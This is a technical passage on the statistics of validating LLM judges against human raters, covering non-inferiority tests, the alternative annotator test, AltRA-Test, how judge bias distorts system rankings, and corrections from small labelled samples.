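A non-inferiority test assumes that the judge is worse than people by at least a certain margin, and the judge passes only if the data rule this out. Researchers need to set this non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they are willing to accept, before the test. They then calculate a confidence interval for the judge's result minus the person's and check that the shortfall is smaller than the margin across the whole interval. An equivalence test also requires that the judge not exceed people by more than the margin. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one in each direction. If each allows a 5% error rate, the pair corresponds to a 90% confidence interval.

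Suppose we compare a judge and a person with the same reference labels. Only the answers on which exactly one of them matches the reference can separate them. If the person alone matches on b of n answers and the judge alone on c, then

difference = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here are three imaginary studies with a margin of 10 percentage points.

| | Small study | Large study | Large study of a better judge |
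|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the person matches | 7 | 140 | 40 |
| Only the judge matches | 5 | 100 | 200 |
| Judge minus person, in points | −4 | −4 | +16 |
| 90% interval | −15.4 to +7.4 | −6.5 to −1.5 | +13.6 to +18.4 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-inferior? | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalent? | Not shown | Yes | No |

In the small study, the difference isn't significant, but the judge could still be 15 points worse than the person. In the first large study, the judge is significantly worse, but the shortfall is almost certainly below 10 points, so the judge passes the non-inferiority test. A judge that fails this test isn't necessarily worse than people, because the study may have been too small to tell.

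The better judge fails the equivalence test because it outperforms the human rater by more than the test allows. That makes sense if the goal is to imitate people, but not if the goal is to get good labels cheaply.

### Interchangeability in medical imaging

Radiologists face the same problem when a new type of scan might replace an old one and nobody knows the true diagnosis. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* explains their solution, called interchangeability. Researchers first measure how often two readers agree when both use the current method. They then measure how often a reader using the new method agrees with a reader using the current one. If switching adds little disagreement, the methods are interchangeable. The individual equivalence index measures the change:

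index = agreement with both readers on the current method − agreement with one reader on each method

*MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* used this index to compare a standard set of spine scans with a simplified one. It bootstrapped the confidence interval by drawing 1,000 random samples of patients with replacement and recalculating the index for each.

For measurements, the index compares how much readings differ. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* applied a version by Obuchowski and colleagues to two X-ray views of children's hips. Four readers measured an angle on each view twice, at least four weeks apart, which showed how much the measurements varied when the view stayed the same. The researchers agreed beforehand on a margin of 3 degrees.

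The same calculation works when software replaces the reader. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* compares the disagreement between AI and human heart measurements with the disagreement among the human measurements. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* adapts the index to compare an AI system with three physicians who estimate children's bone age. Because the index compares individual raters, human or automated, with each other, it avoids the error of scoring the judge against a majority vote.

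However, a small index doesn't always mean that the new reader is nearly as accurate. Suppose the labels are yes or no, people are right with probability q, the judge is right with probability j, and mistakes are independent. Then

index = (2q − 1)(q − j)

If people are right 90% of the time and the judge is right 86% of the time, the index is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. If people are right only 60% of the time, a coin toss has an index of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The coin's index is lower, and so looks better, because people who hardly agree with one another lose little agreement when a coin replaces one of them.

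### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with each person separately. It needs at least three people, and Calderon and colleagues, who proposed it, recommend 50 to 100 items. The test first holds out one person. On each item, the judge and the held-out person each get a score, which is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, the score depends on the distance from the remaining people's ratings.

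The judge wins an item if it is at least as close to the other raters as the held-out person is, and the person wins if the reverse is true, so a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose that over 100 items the judge is closer on 10, the person is closer on 14, and they tie on 76. The judge's win rate is then 0.86 and the person's is 0.90.

The next step applies the margin. The judge beats this person if the data show that

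judge's win rate > person's win rate − margin

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The margin is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money and effort and their labels are usually more reliable. A paired t-test checks whether the shortfall is smaller than the margin. In the example, the shortfall is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.049. With a margin of 0.15, the shortfall is 0.11 below the margin, or 2.2 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.014. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is 0.11 and the judge doesn't beat this person.

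Researchers repeat this for every person, which gives the judge several chances to succeed by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for this by sorting the p-values and comparing them with rising thresholds. For three people, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.014 and 0.20, the first two are below their thresholds, so the judge beats two of the three people. It passes the whole test if it beats at least half of them.

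With yes-or-no labels and three people, an item can separate the judge from the held-out person only if they give different labels and the other two people agree. Every other item is a tie. When one label dominates, nearly all items are ties, and the difference in win rates is close to zero even for a useless judge. Calderon and colleagues found this problem in SummEval, where the experts' majority score for factual consistency was 5 on 89% of summaries. They acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral-v3, a small open model, had a win rate of 0.87 on factual consistency, compared with about 0.45 for the other models, because it also gave mostly 5s. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that each label counts equally.

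Calderon and colleagues also prove which judge is optimal under their test. For categories, the optimal judge always gives the whole panel's majority label, and for numerical ratings it gives the panel's mean. Such a judge has a win rate of 1 against every person. If the held-out person voted with the majority, the two give the same label and tie, which counts as a win. If not, the person's label had no more votes than the majority label, and it loses one when the person is held out, so the judge scores higher. "Optimal" here means closest to the panel, so on an item where the whole panel is wrong, a judge that gives the right answer loses to every member.

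### Results and the choice of judge

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, nearly all the models passed on four datasets, and none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Adding four worked examples allowed two models to pass on SummEval. The MT-Bench test used only three people, with about 82 items each, so it may have been too small to rule out a shortfall, and its negative result doesn't refute the claim by Zheng and colleagues about GPT-4.

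Whether a model passed often depended on the margin. With a margin above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and with a margin below 0.05, models failed on all but one dataset. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, which is reasonable only if the researchers justify it before seeing the results.

The margin and the sample size must be chosen together, as small studies show. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) ran the test with three graduate students on sets of 74 and 72 questions. Suppose a judge and three people are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items. With 72 items, the difference in win rates has a standard error of about 0.045. The judge would easily pass with a margin of 0.2, but with a margin of 0.1 it would fail almost half the time, even though it is as accurate as the people.

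The correction for multiple tests accounts for comparing a judge with several people, but not for trying many judges and keeping the best. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of student responses on 103 criteria. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the criteria (87%), but only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations tested (42%) passed. The paper rightly presents the 87% as an upper bound, because each criterion had about 56 chances to produce a pass. If 56 inadequate judges each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 94% of the time. The real combinations are not independent, and luck can't explain a pass rate of 42%, but the calculation shows why researchers should choose a judge on one set of items and test it on another.

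A variant of the test checks whether a judge is more accurate than people. If researchers know the correct answers, they can score the judge and each person against those answers, rather than against the other people's, and set the margin to zero. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam on which three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

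### Putting the judge on the panel

Researchers can measure how the panel's agreement changes when the judge replaces one of its members, rather than comparing the judge with each person. The Statistical Turing Test, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), does this for each member in turn and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if an equivalence test shows that the mixed panels' alpha is close enough to the human panel's.

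The margin in this test is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labeled the same items, which makes it unstable. If the fraction is one half, groups with alphas of 0.60 and 0.40 give a margin of 0.10. Another pair of groups might happen to have alphas of 0.60 and 0.58. The margin would then be only 0.01, and hardly any judge could pass.

Both this test and the alternative annotator test require the same people to label many items. Crowdworkers often label only a few items each, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their team includes all three authors of the alternative annotator test. Their AltRA-Test repeats the following steps several hundred times:

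1. Draw a sample of items with replacement.
2. Draw three human labels for each item.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add the margin.

Roughly speaking, the judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. The resampling is paired, so both panels contain the same items and share two of the three labels. An unusually easy sample therefore raises both alphas and has less effect on the difference.

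The margin is 10% of human disagreement, defined as 1 minus the human panel's alpha. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha mustn't fall below 0.56. If the human panel's alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. Omar and colleagues chose 10% by simulating judges, some more accurate and some less accurate than the simulated people. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98% of the more accurate judges passed, and about 1% of the less accurate ones did. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate judges passed. With yes-or-no labels, only 82% of the more accurate judges passed, even with 200 items.

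### How inaccurate can a passing judge be?

The margins in these tests apply to win rates or to alpha, so it isn't obvious how many mistakes they allow. We can work this out for a simple case with three people, equally common yes and no labels, and independent mistakes. In this case, the shortfall in the alternative annotator test equals the imaging index, (2q − 1)(q − j). In AltRA-Test, the judge's label affects two of the panel's three pairs, so a 10% rise in the panel's disagreement allows the judge to disagree with people 15% more often than they disagree with one another. The table gives the accuracy above which a judge would pass with unlimited items.

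| People's accuracy | Kappa between people | Alternative annotator test, margin 0.2 | Alternative annotator test, margin 0.1 | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 65% | 78% | 87% |
| 80% | 0.36 | A coin toss passes | 63% | 72% |
| 70% | 0.16 | A coin toss passes | A coin toss passes | 54% |

If experts are right 90% of the time, a judge that is right 66% of the time could pass the test with the margin recommended for experts, even though it makes more than three times as many mistakes. Someone might accept that for a large saving, but few readers would infer it from the claim that the judge can replace an expert. Researchers should therefore work out how many extra mistakes a margin allows before they choose it.

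The table also shows that weak panels make these tests easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their test by choosing poor annotators. They advise researchers to report human-human agreement and, if it is low, to label more items and use a margin of 0.1 or less.

AltRA-Test also fails when people hardly agree. If a judge labels at random, only the pair of human labels in the mixed panel still agrees beyond chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its original value. If the human alpha is R, the loss is two thirds of R. This is within the margin when

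(2/3) × R < 0.1 × (1 − R), so R < 0.13

Simulations by Omar and colleagues fit this calculation. A random judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2.

### AltRA-Test on real data

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so there were 201 judge-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering, 71 pairs (35%) passed. When each judge used its best prompt for each dataset, 95 (47%) passed, but this figure is too favorable because the prompts were chosen on the test data. With the best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, 83 pairs passed.

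The dataset affected whether a judge passed more than the choice of judge did. Every judge passed when rating restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how lonely the author of a text was. People had an alpha of 0.90 on the loneliness ratings, and replacing one of their labels with a judge's lowered it to 0.61 at best with the default prompt. A pass means very little when people barely agree with each other, as in the SOMOS dataset of synthetic speech, where their alpha was only 0.05 and all seven judges passed with their best prompts. Five of the 20 datasets have a human alpha below the recommended minimum of 0.2, but the totals include them.

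Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only 70 to 150 to pass. A judge whose quality is close to the limit may need more.

The best evidence for the test comes from CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with known correct labels. People labeled about 94% of them correctly on average. Of the 9 configurations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test therefore gave the right decision in 44 of 45 cases, but most were easy, because in 33 of them adding the judge lowered alpha from 0.88 to 0.84 or less, far more than the margin of about 0.01. The other 12 all used Gemini models, so the evidence on close cases comes from one model family.

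The choice of test also affects which judges pass. Omar and colleagues ran both AltRA-Test and the alternative annotator test, with a margin of 0.1, on the nine datasets that allowed it. The two tests accepted similar numbers of judges, 44 and 42 out of 94, but their results differed in 26 cases. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test accepted 9 of 11 judges and the alternative annotator test accepted none. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, AltRA-Test accepted 4 and the alternative annotator test accepted 9. Neither dataset has known correct labels, so nobody can tell which test was right.

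### A z-score based on three people

*Judge's Verdict* expresses its rule for "human-like" judges as a z-score. Three people and the judge rate the same answers, and

z = (judge's average kappa with the three people − average kappa of the human pairs) / standard deviation of the human pairs

A judge is human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of 54 judges, 36 correlated well enough with people to qualify for this step, and the paper classed 23 of them as human-like and 4 as super-consistent.

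Three people form only three pairs, far too few to estimate a standard deviation. Suppose the pairs have kappas of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. The standard deviation is 0.016, so a judge with an average kappa of 0.78 has a z-score of −1.2 and fails. If the pairs instead have kappas of 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84, the standard deviation is 0.033, and the same judge passes with a z-score of −0.6. The average human kappa is 0.80 in both cases, so the judge passes in the second only because agreement varies more between the human pairs.

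The formula also wrongly uses the spread of single pairs. The judge's figure is an average over several pairs, and averages vary less. In the first example, the three people's average kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. With three people, the spread of these averages is always half the spread of the pairs, so the formula's human-like range is twice as wide as one based on how much individual people differ.

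*Judge's Verdict* reports a human average kappa of 0.801, but its published z-scores don't fit that figure. A judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78. If the average is 0.801 and the standard deviation is about 0.025, as the scores of the passing judges roughly imply, only about half of the 27 judges in the top two classes would be within one standard deviation of it, and none would be super-consistent. The paper describes its human baseline as changing with the judge under test, but the kappas between people shouldn't depend on the judge.

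Even with a better estimate of the spread, this rule wouldn't be a non-inferiority test, because it has no margin based on acceptable losses and no confidence interval for the judge's kappa.

### Shared errors and minority views

No test that relies on human labels alone can detect mistakes that the whole panel makes. Suppose three people label 100 answers correctly except for 15 confident but false ones, which they all pass. A judge that makes the same 15 mistakes ties with every person on every answer and passes the alternative annotator test with any positive margin. A perfect judge loses to every person on those 15 answers, a shortfall of 0.15, and with 100 answers it fails even with the 0.2 margin for experts.

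Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also simulated people and judges who tended to choose the same wrong label when they made a mistake, and only 2% of the judges that were less accurate than people passed AltRA-Test. This result is reassuring about a moderate shared tendency, but it doesn't cover a false belief that everyone holds, because the simulated people still usually made their mistakes on different items. Detecting such a belief requires items with independently known answers.

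A judge can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of people who disagreed about the correct labels. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed. When that group dominated the panel, judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer random mistakes than the people did. These results are appropriate if the judge is meant to reproduce what most of the panel would say, but not if both groups' opinions matter.

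Their first remedy is to run the test within each group. DICES-350 has 123 annotators, whom they divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with the full panel, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, and one also failed in two other groups. Omar and colleagues conclude that these judges are misaligned with the Latinx group. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because all the failures were narrow and running 13 tests on each judge makes at least one failure more likely. The results do justify collecting more labels from Latinx annotators before using these judges.

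The second remedy is an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, which rejects a judge that raises alpha by more than the margin. A judge that always gives the majority's answer would often fail this version, because adding that judge makes the panel look more unanimous than people are. The equivalence version needs many more items. With a slightly wider margin of 12.5%, simulated judges that were exactly as accurate as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. It also doesn't show whose views a judge reflects. A judge that follows the majority but makes some random mistakes can have the same effect on alpha as a typical person, even though it takes the minority's side only by accident.

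Calderon and colleagues suggest changing the weights instead. Researchers can give more weight to items that a single person flagged, or to annotators from the group most affected. The weights determine how much a minority's objection counts, so researchers should set and publish them before the test, as they would the margin.

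## Does agreement on single items carry over to scores and rankings?

Many people use a judge only to learn how often a system succeeds or which of several systems is best, and never look at its individual labels. A low error rate on single answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for the judge to lead them to the right conclusion.

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 and is typically off by one point, in either direction at random. Its average over 400 answers is typically off by 1 / √400 = 0.05 points. But if it also overrates one system by 0.2 points, scoring more answers won't remove that error.

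### From verdicts to pass rates

With pass-or-fail verdicts, random mistakes don't cancel out completely, but they affect comparisons in a predictable way. Let "pass" be the positive label, so that sensitivity is the share of good answers the judge passes and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. For a system with a true pass rate of θ,

reported rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

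A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 reports 62% for a system whose true pass rate is 60%, and 55% for one whose true pass rate is 50%. Both figures are too high, but the order is right. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, subtracting one equation from the other gives

reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For this judge it is 0.7, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. Any judge with a positive J will rank the systems correctly if it grades enough answers. The number of answers needed is roughly proportional to 1 / J², so a judge with a J of 0.2 needs about 25 times as many as a perfect judge.

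### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

On this basis, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers comparing systems should choose the judge with the highest J. They recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1) / 2 and, unlike kappa, doesn't depend on prevalence. In one of their examples, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one.

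| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Raw agreement and kappa are both higher for judge B, but judge A preserves more of any true difference between systems. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking systems in 75.2% of the simulated choices, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy. These percentages are only a rough guide because half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing, which is unlikely among real candidates.

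J doesn't account for noise in the reported rates. A judge's ability to detect a small gap depends on J / √(r(1 − r)), where r is the rate of violations the judge reports. This is 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B, so they need almost the same number of responses. If violations were rarer, judge B would need fewer than judge A. Balanced accuracy is a better default than raw agreement, but the best judge also depends on how common violations are in the systems under test.

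### Errors that differ between systems

The argument for J assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every system, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two judges grade systems A and B, which both have a true pass rate of 60%.

| | Noisy judge | Uneven judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 70% for both systems | 90% for both systems |
| Bad answers passed | 30% for both systems | 20% for A, 30% for B |
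| Reported pass rates | 54% and 54% | 62% and 66% |
| Raw agreement with the truth | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The uneven judge is much better on single answers, but its scores show a gap between the systems that doesn't exist. With 100 answers per system, a 4-point gap could easily be sampling noise. With 10,000, the same gap is nearly six standard errors wide, so collecting more answers makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

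Real judges can be far more uneven than this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on multiple-choice responses from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology questions, Mistral Large passed 75% of Gemma's correct responses and 99% of Qwen's. Its verdicts made Qwen look 12.7 points more accurate, but Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate.

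The design of the task may have contributed to this reversal, perhaps because some of Gemma's correct responses contained too little reasoning to assess once the final answer was hidden. The other judge, which belongs to the Gemma family, passed the same share of those correct responses as Mistral Large did. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, Mistral Large still put Qwen 4.6 points ahead.

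Shared mistakes are another cause of uneven errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. On MT-Bench, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4 favored models from its own family, a bias that more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove.

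### Rankings in practice

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that an evaluator can agree closely with people on single answers but score models inaccurately, or agree less closely but still rank them accurately. Thirteen judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, a task on which people almost always agreed. Some judges that matched people on more than 90% of answers still gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one, and even the best judges were up to 5 points off. A simple rule that passes any answer containing the reference text had a Scott's pi of only 0.64, but it ranked the models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The rule's errors were consistent across models, and the models were also easy to rank because they ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo.

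Newer evidence is less reassuring about rankings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges grade 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. People's votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems.

| Judge | Kappa with people's votes | Pairs of systems ranked in the opposite order, of 36 | Clear winners identified, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 22 |
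| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 7 |

All the kappas are low, partly because each comparison had only one visitor's vote. Han and Kim also excluded comparisons that voters called ties but let the judges call ties, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Kappa did put the five judges in roughly the right order, but a reader couldn't have told from a value of 0.27 that the ranking would be nearly right. The larger Claude models matched voters less well than Haiku did, but their verdicts weren't necessarily less correct.

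The study also separates noise from bias. Haiku and Flash-Lite were less noisy than individual voters. They needed only 25 verdicts to identify the better system reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs, while people needed 50 or more votes for eight pairs. Opus failed to identify the winner reliably in eight pairs, and Luna in 16, with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

Researchers without human labels often check a result with a judge from another provider. When Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed, they were right about 22 of the 23 pairs, no better than either alone, because they shared the one mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better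 only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Rankings are usually most stable when the systems differ widely in quality. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, capable judges agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, but their rankings were least stable for the systems in between. The judges also used the scoring scale differently, so scores from different judges don't belong on the same leaderboard.

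### Picking the best answer to a prompt

Some developers generate several answers to each prompt and have a judge choose one. The overall correlation between the judge's scores and human scores can be misleading here because it reflects differences between prompts as well as differences between answers to the same prompt.

| | Easy prompt, A | Easy prompt, B | Hard prompt, A | Hard prompt, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
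| True quality | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Judge's score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The correlation is 0.96, because the judge recognizes that answers to the easy prompt are better. Yet it picks the worse answer both times.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have. GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs of similar answers, leaving the choice to chance. On a separate set of pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised the improvement from 21% to 61% of the maximum, but that set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately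 bad answer, which inflate both figures. The reference scores came with the dataset, so the study measures agreement with those scores rather than directly with people.

Landesberg suggests that overall correlation can still be appropriate for comparing systems across many prompts. But in the table above, the judge also ranks the systems in the wrong order, giving B an average of 0.55 and A an average of 0.45. If all systems answer the same prompts, the judge has to recognize differences between their answers, but an overall correlation may mostly reflect differences between the prompts.

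A judge tested on pairs will also do worse when it has to choose among more answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found this drop when judges had to find a verified research report among four to seven flawed ones. Some of the drop occurs because each added wrong answer gives the judge another chance to err. If a judge prefers the right answer to each of five wrong ones 90% of the time, independently, it picks the right one only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

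### Pooled, per-criterion and per-answer agreement

When a rubric has several criteria, judges can agree well on the total score but poorly on one criterion. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) had three AI judges rate the reasons that AI systems gave for investment decisions. The average weighted kappa between judges was 0.72 for the total score, but only 0.20 for one of the six criteria, whether the reasons took account of constraints such as available cash. The judges also agreed in marking down short but correct reasons, which averaged 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for ordinary ones. Kappa can't reveal a penalty that all the judges apply. The study also didn't compare the judges with people.

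Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria. Answers meet criterion A 80% of the time and criterion B 5% of the time, and the judge's kappa is 0.9 on A and 0.2 on B. They put the pooled kappa at about 0.85 and the average of the two kappas at 0.55. If the judge uses each label as often as the person does, the counts for 1,000 answers are as follows.

| | Criterion A | Criterion B | Pooled |
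|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 784 | 12 | 796 |
| Only the person says "met" | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Only the judge says "met" | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Both say "unmet" | 184 | 912 | 1,096 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The pooled kappa is then 0.89. Rao and Callison-Burch say it is high because criterion A dominates the pool, but each criterion contributes 1,000 decisions. As in the earlier pooling example, kappa is high partly because the judge's labels reflect which criterion is harder.

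If the rubric produces one verdict per answer, agreement on that verdict depends on the rule for combining the criteria. When the two criteria are unrelated and an answer must meet both to pass, kappa for the verdict is 0.20, because the verdict depends almost entirely on criterion B. If meeting either one is enough, kappa is 0.86. Researchers should calculate agreement on the verdict they will use, as well as on each criterion. A judge's mistakes on one answer often occur together, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole answers rather than single decisions.

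In Zhu's science-question study, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions on whole answers were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark. The judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that answers lacked and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those they contained, so it would pass too many answers. Five of the 130 items caused 25 of its 85 errors. Those five could be rewritten, but a single coefficient would not identify them.

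### Correcting scores with a small labeled sample

Researchers can often remove a judge's bias from an average score. They have people label a random sample of the answers, run the judge on the same sample, and use the differences to adjust the judge's average score on the full set.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, solves the pass-rate equation for θ:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / J

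For the uneven judge above, this correction gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60 for system A and (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.60 for system B, so the false gap disappears. But if researchers measure the judge's error rates only on A and apply them to both systems, B's corrected rate is (0.66 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.66, and the false gap grows from 4 points to nearly 6.

In its simplest form, prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's score on the full set by the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample. If people pass 60% of B's sample and the judge passes 66%, researchers subtract 6 points from the judge's full-set score. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

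Neither correction requires the judge to be interchangeable with a person. The judge can be far too lenient, or make mistakes that no person would, because the human-labelled sample measures its average error. Agreement on single answers determines how many human labels the judge saves. If the judge can grade unlimited answers, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction phi squared, where phi is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. For system B, phi is 0.62, so 200 human labels with the judge are as informative as about 325 without it. With the same random sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone only if phi is above 0.71.

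Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found that none of seven judges met the corresponding condition on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. They give an example in which about 200 labels produce a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected pass rate there is zero, so the correction cuts off the lower half of the interval. Estimating system A's pass rate to within 5 points with this correction takes about 370 labels.

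The Rogan–Gladen correction lets researchers reuse measured error rates when the share of good answers changes. A fixed adjustment wouldn't carry over, because a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 overstates a 60% pass rate by 2 points and a 30% pass rate by 11 points. This reuse assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it corrected a model's decisions about whether two review comments were similar. None of its 164 labeled pairs consisted of two comments written by people, and the paper acknowledges that the assumption is untested.

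When the assumption fails, a shared correction can make a comparison less accurate. On the biology questions, Fiedler measured the errors that the judge, Mistral Large, made on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores. This increased the judge's false lead for Qwen from 12.7 points to 33. Using separate samples for each model and PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the actual 4.8. On mathematics, the judge's J didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead when the models were almost equal. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction.

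A low J also magnifies sampling error. From the error rates in Fiedler's biology sample, we'd expect Mistral Large to pass 88% of Qwen's test answers, but it passed 83%. Dividing this 5-point gap by a J of 0.38 makes the corrected accuracy 14 points too low. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

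Researchers comparing systems should therefore label a random sample from each one and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, with confidence intervals. The correction applies only to averages, so it doesn't improve the judge's choice between two particular answers. It also treats the human labels as correct, so the labelers' consistent mistakes remain in the corrected score.

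## What must be shown for an overseer that looks for rare failures?

An overseer's users act on individual cases, so they need it to find the few answers or actions that went wrong. Correcting an average for the judge's errors does little to help with this. Overall agreement hardly measures it, because nearly all of the agreement comes from ordinary cases. This is how the judge described earlier reached 99% agreement without flagging anything.

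In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had small open models check whether a medical chatbot's answers recommended lab tests or a specialist. Very few answers did. A Llama model and an OLMo model agreed on 97.6% of answers, but their kappa was 0.000. The OLMo model and a Qwen model agreed on 96.2%, but their kappa was 0.375 because they flagged some of the same answers, so raw agreement ranked the wrong pair higher.

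### Sensitivity, false alarms and precision

An overseer's users need to know its sensitivity (the share of true failures it flags) and how many false alarms it raises per thousand cases. Together with the prevalence p, these determine its precision, which is the share of flags that are right:

precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

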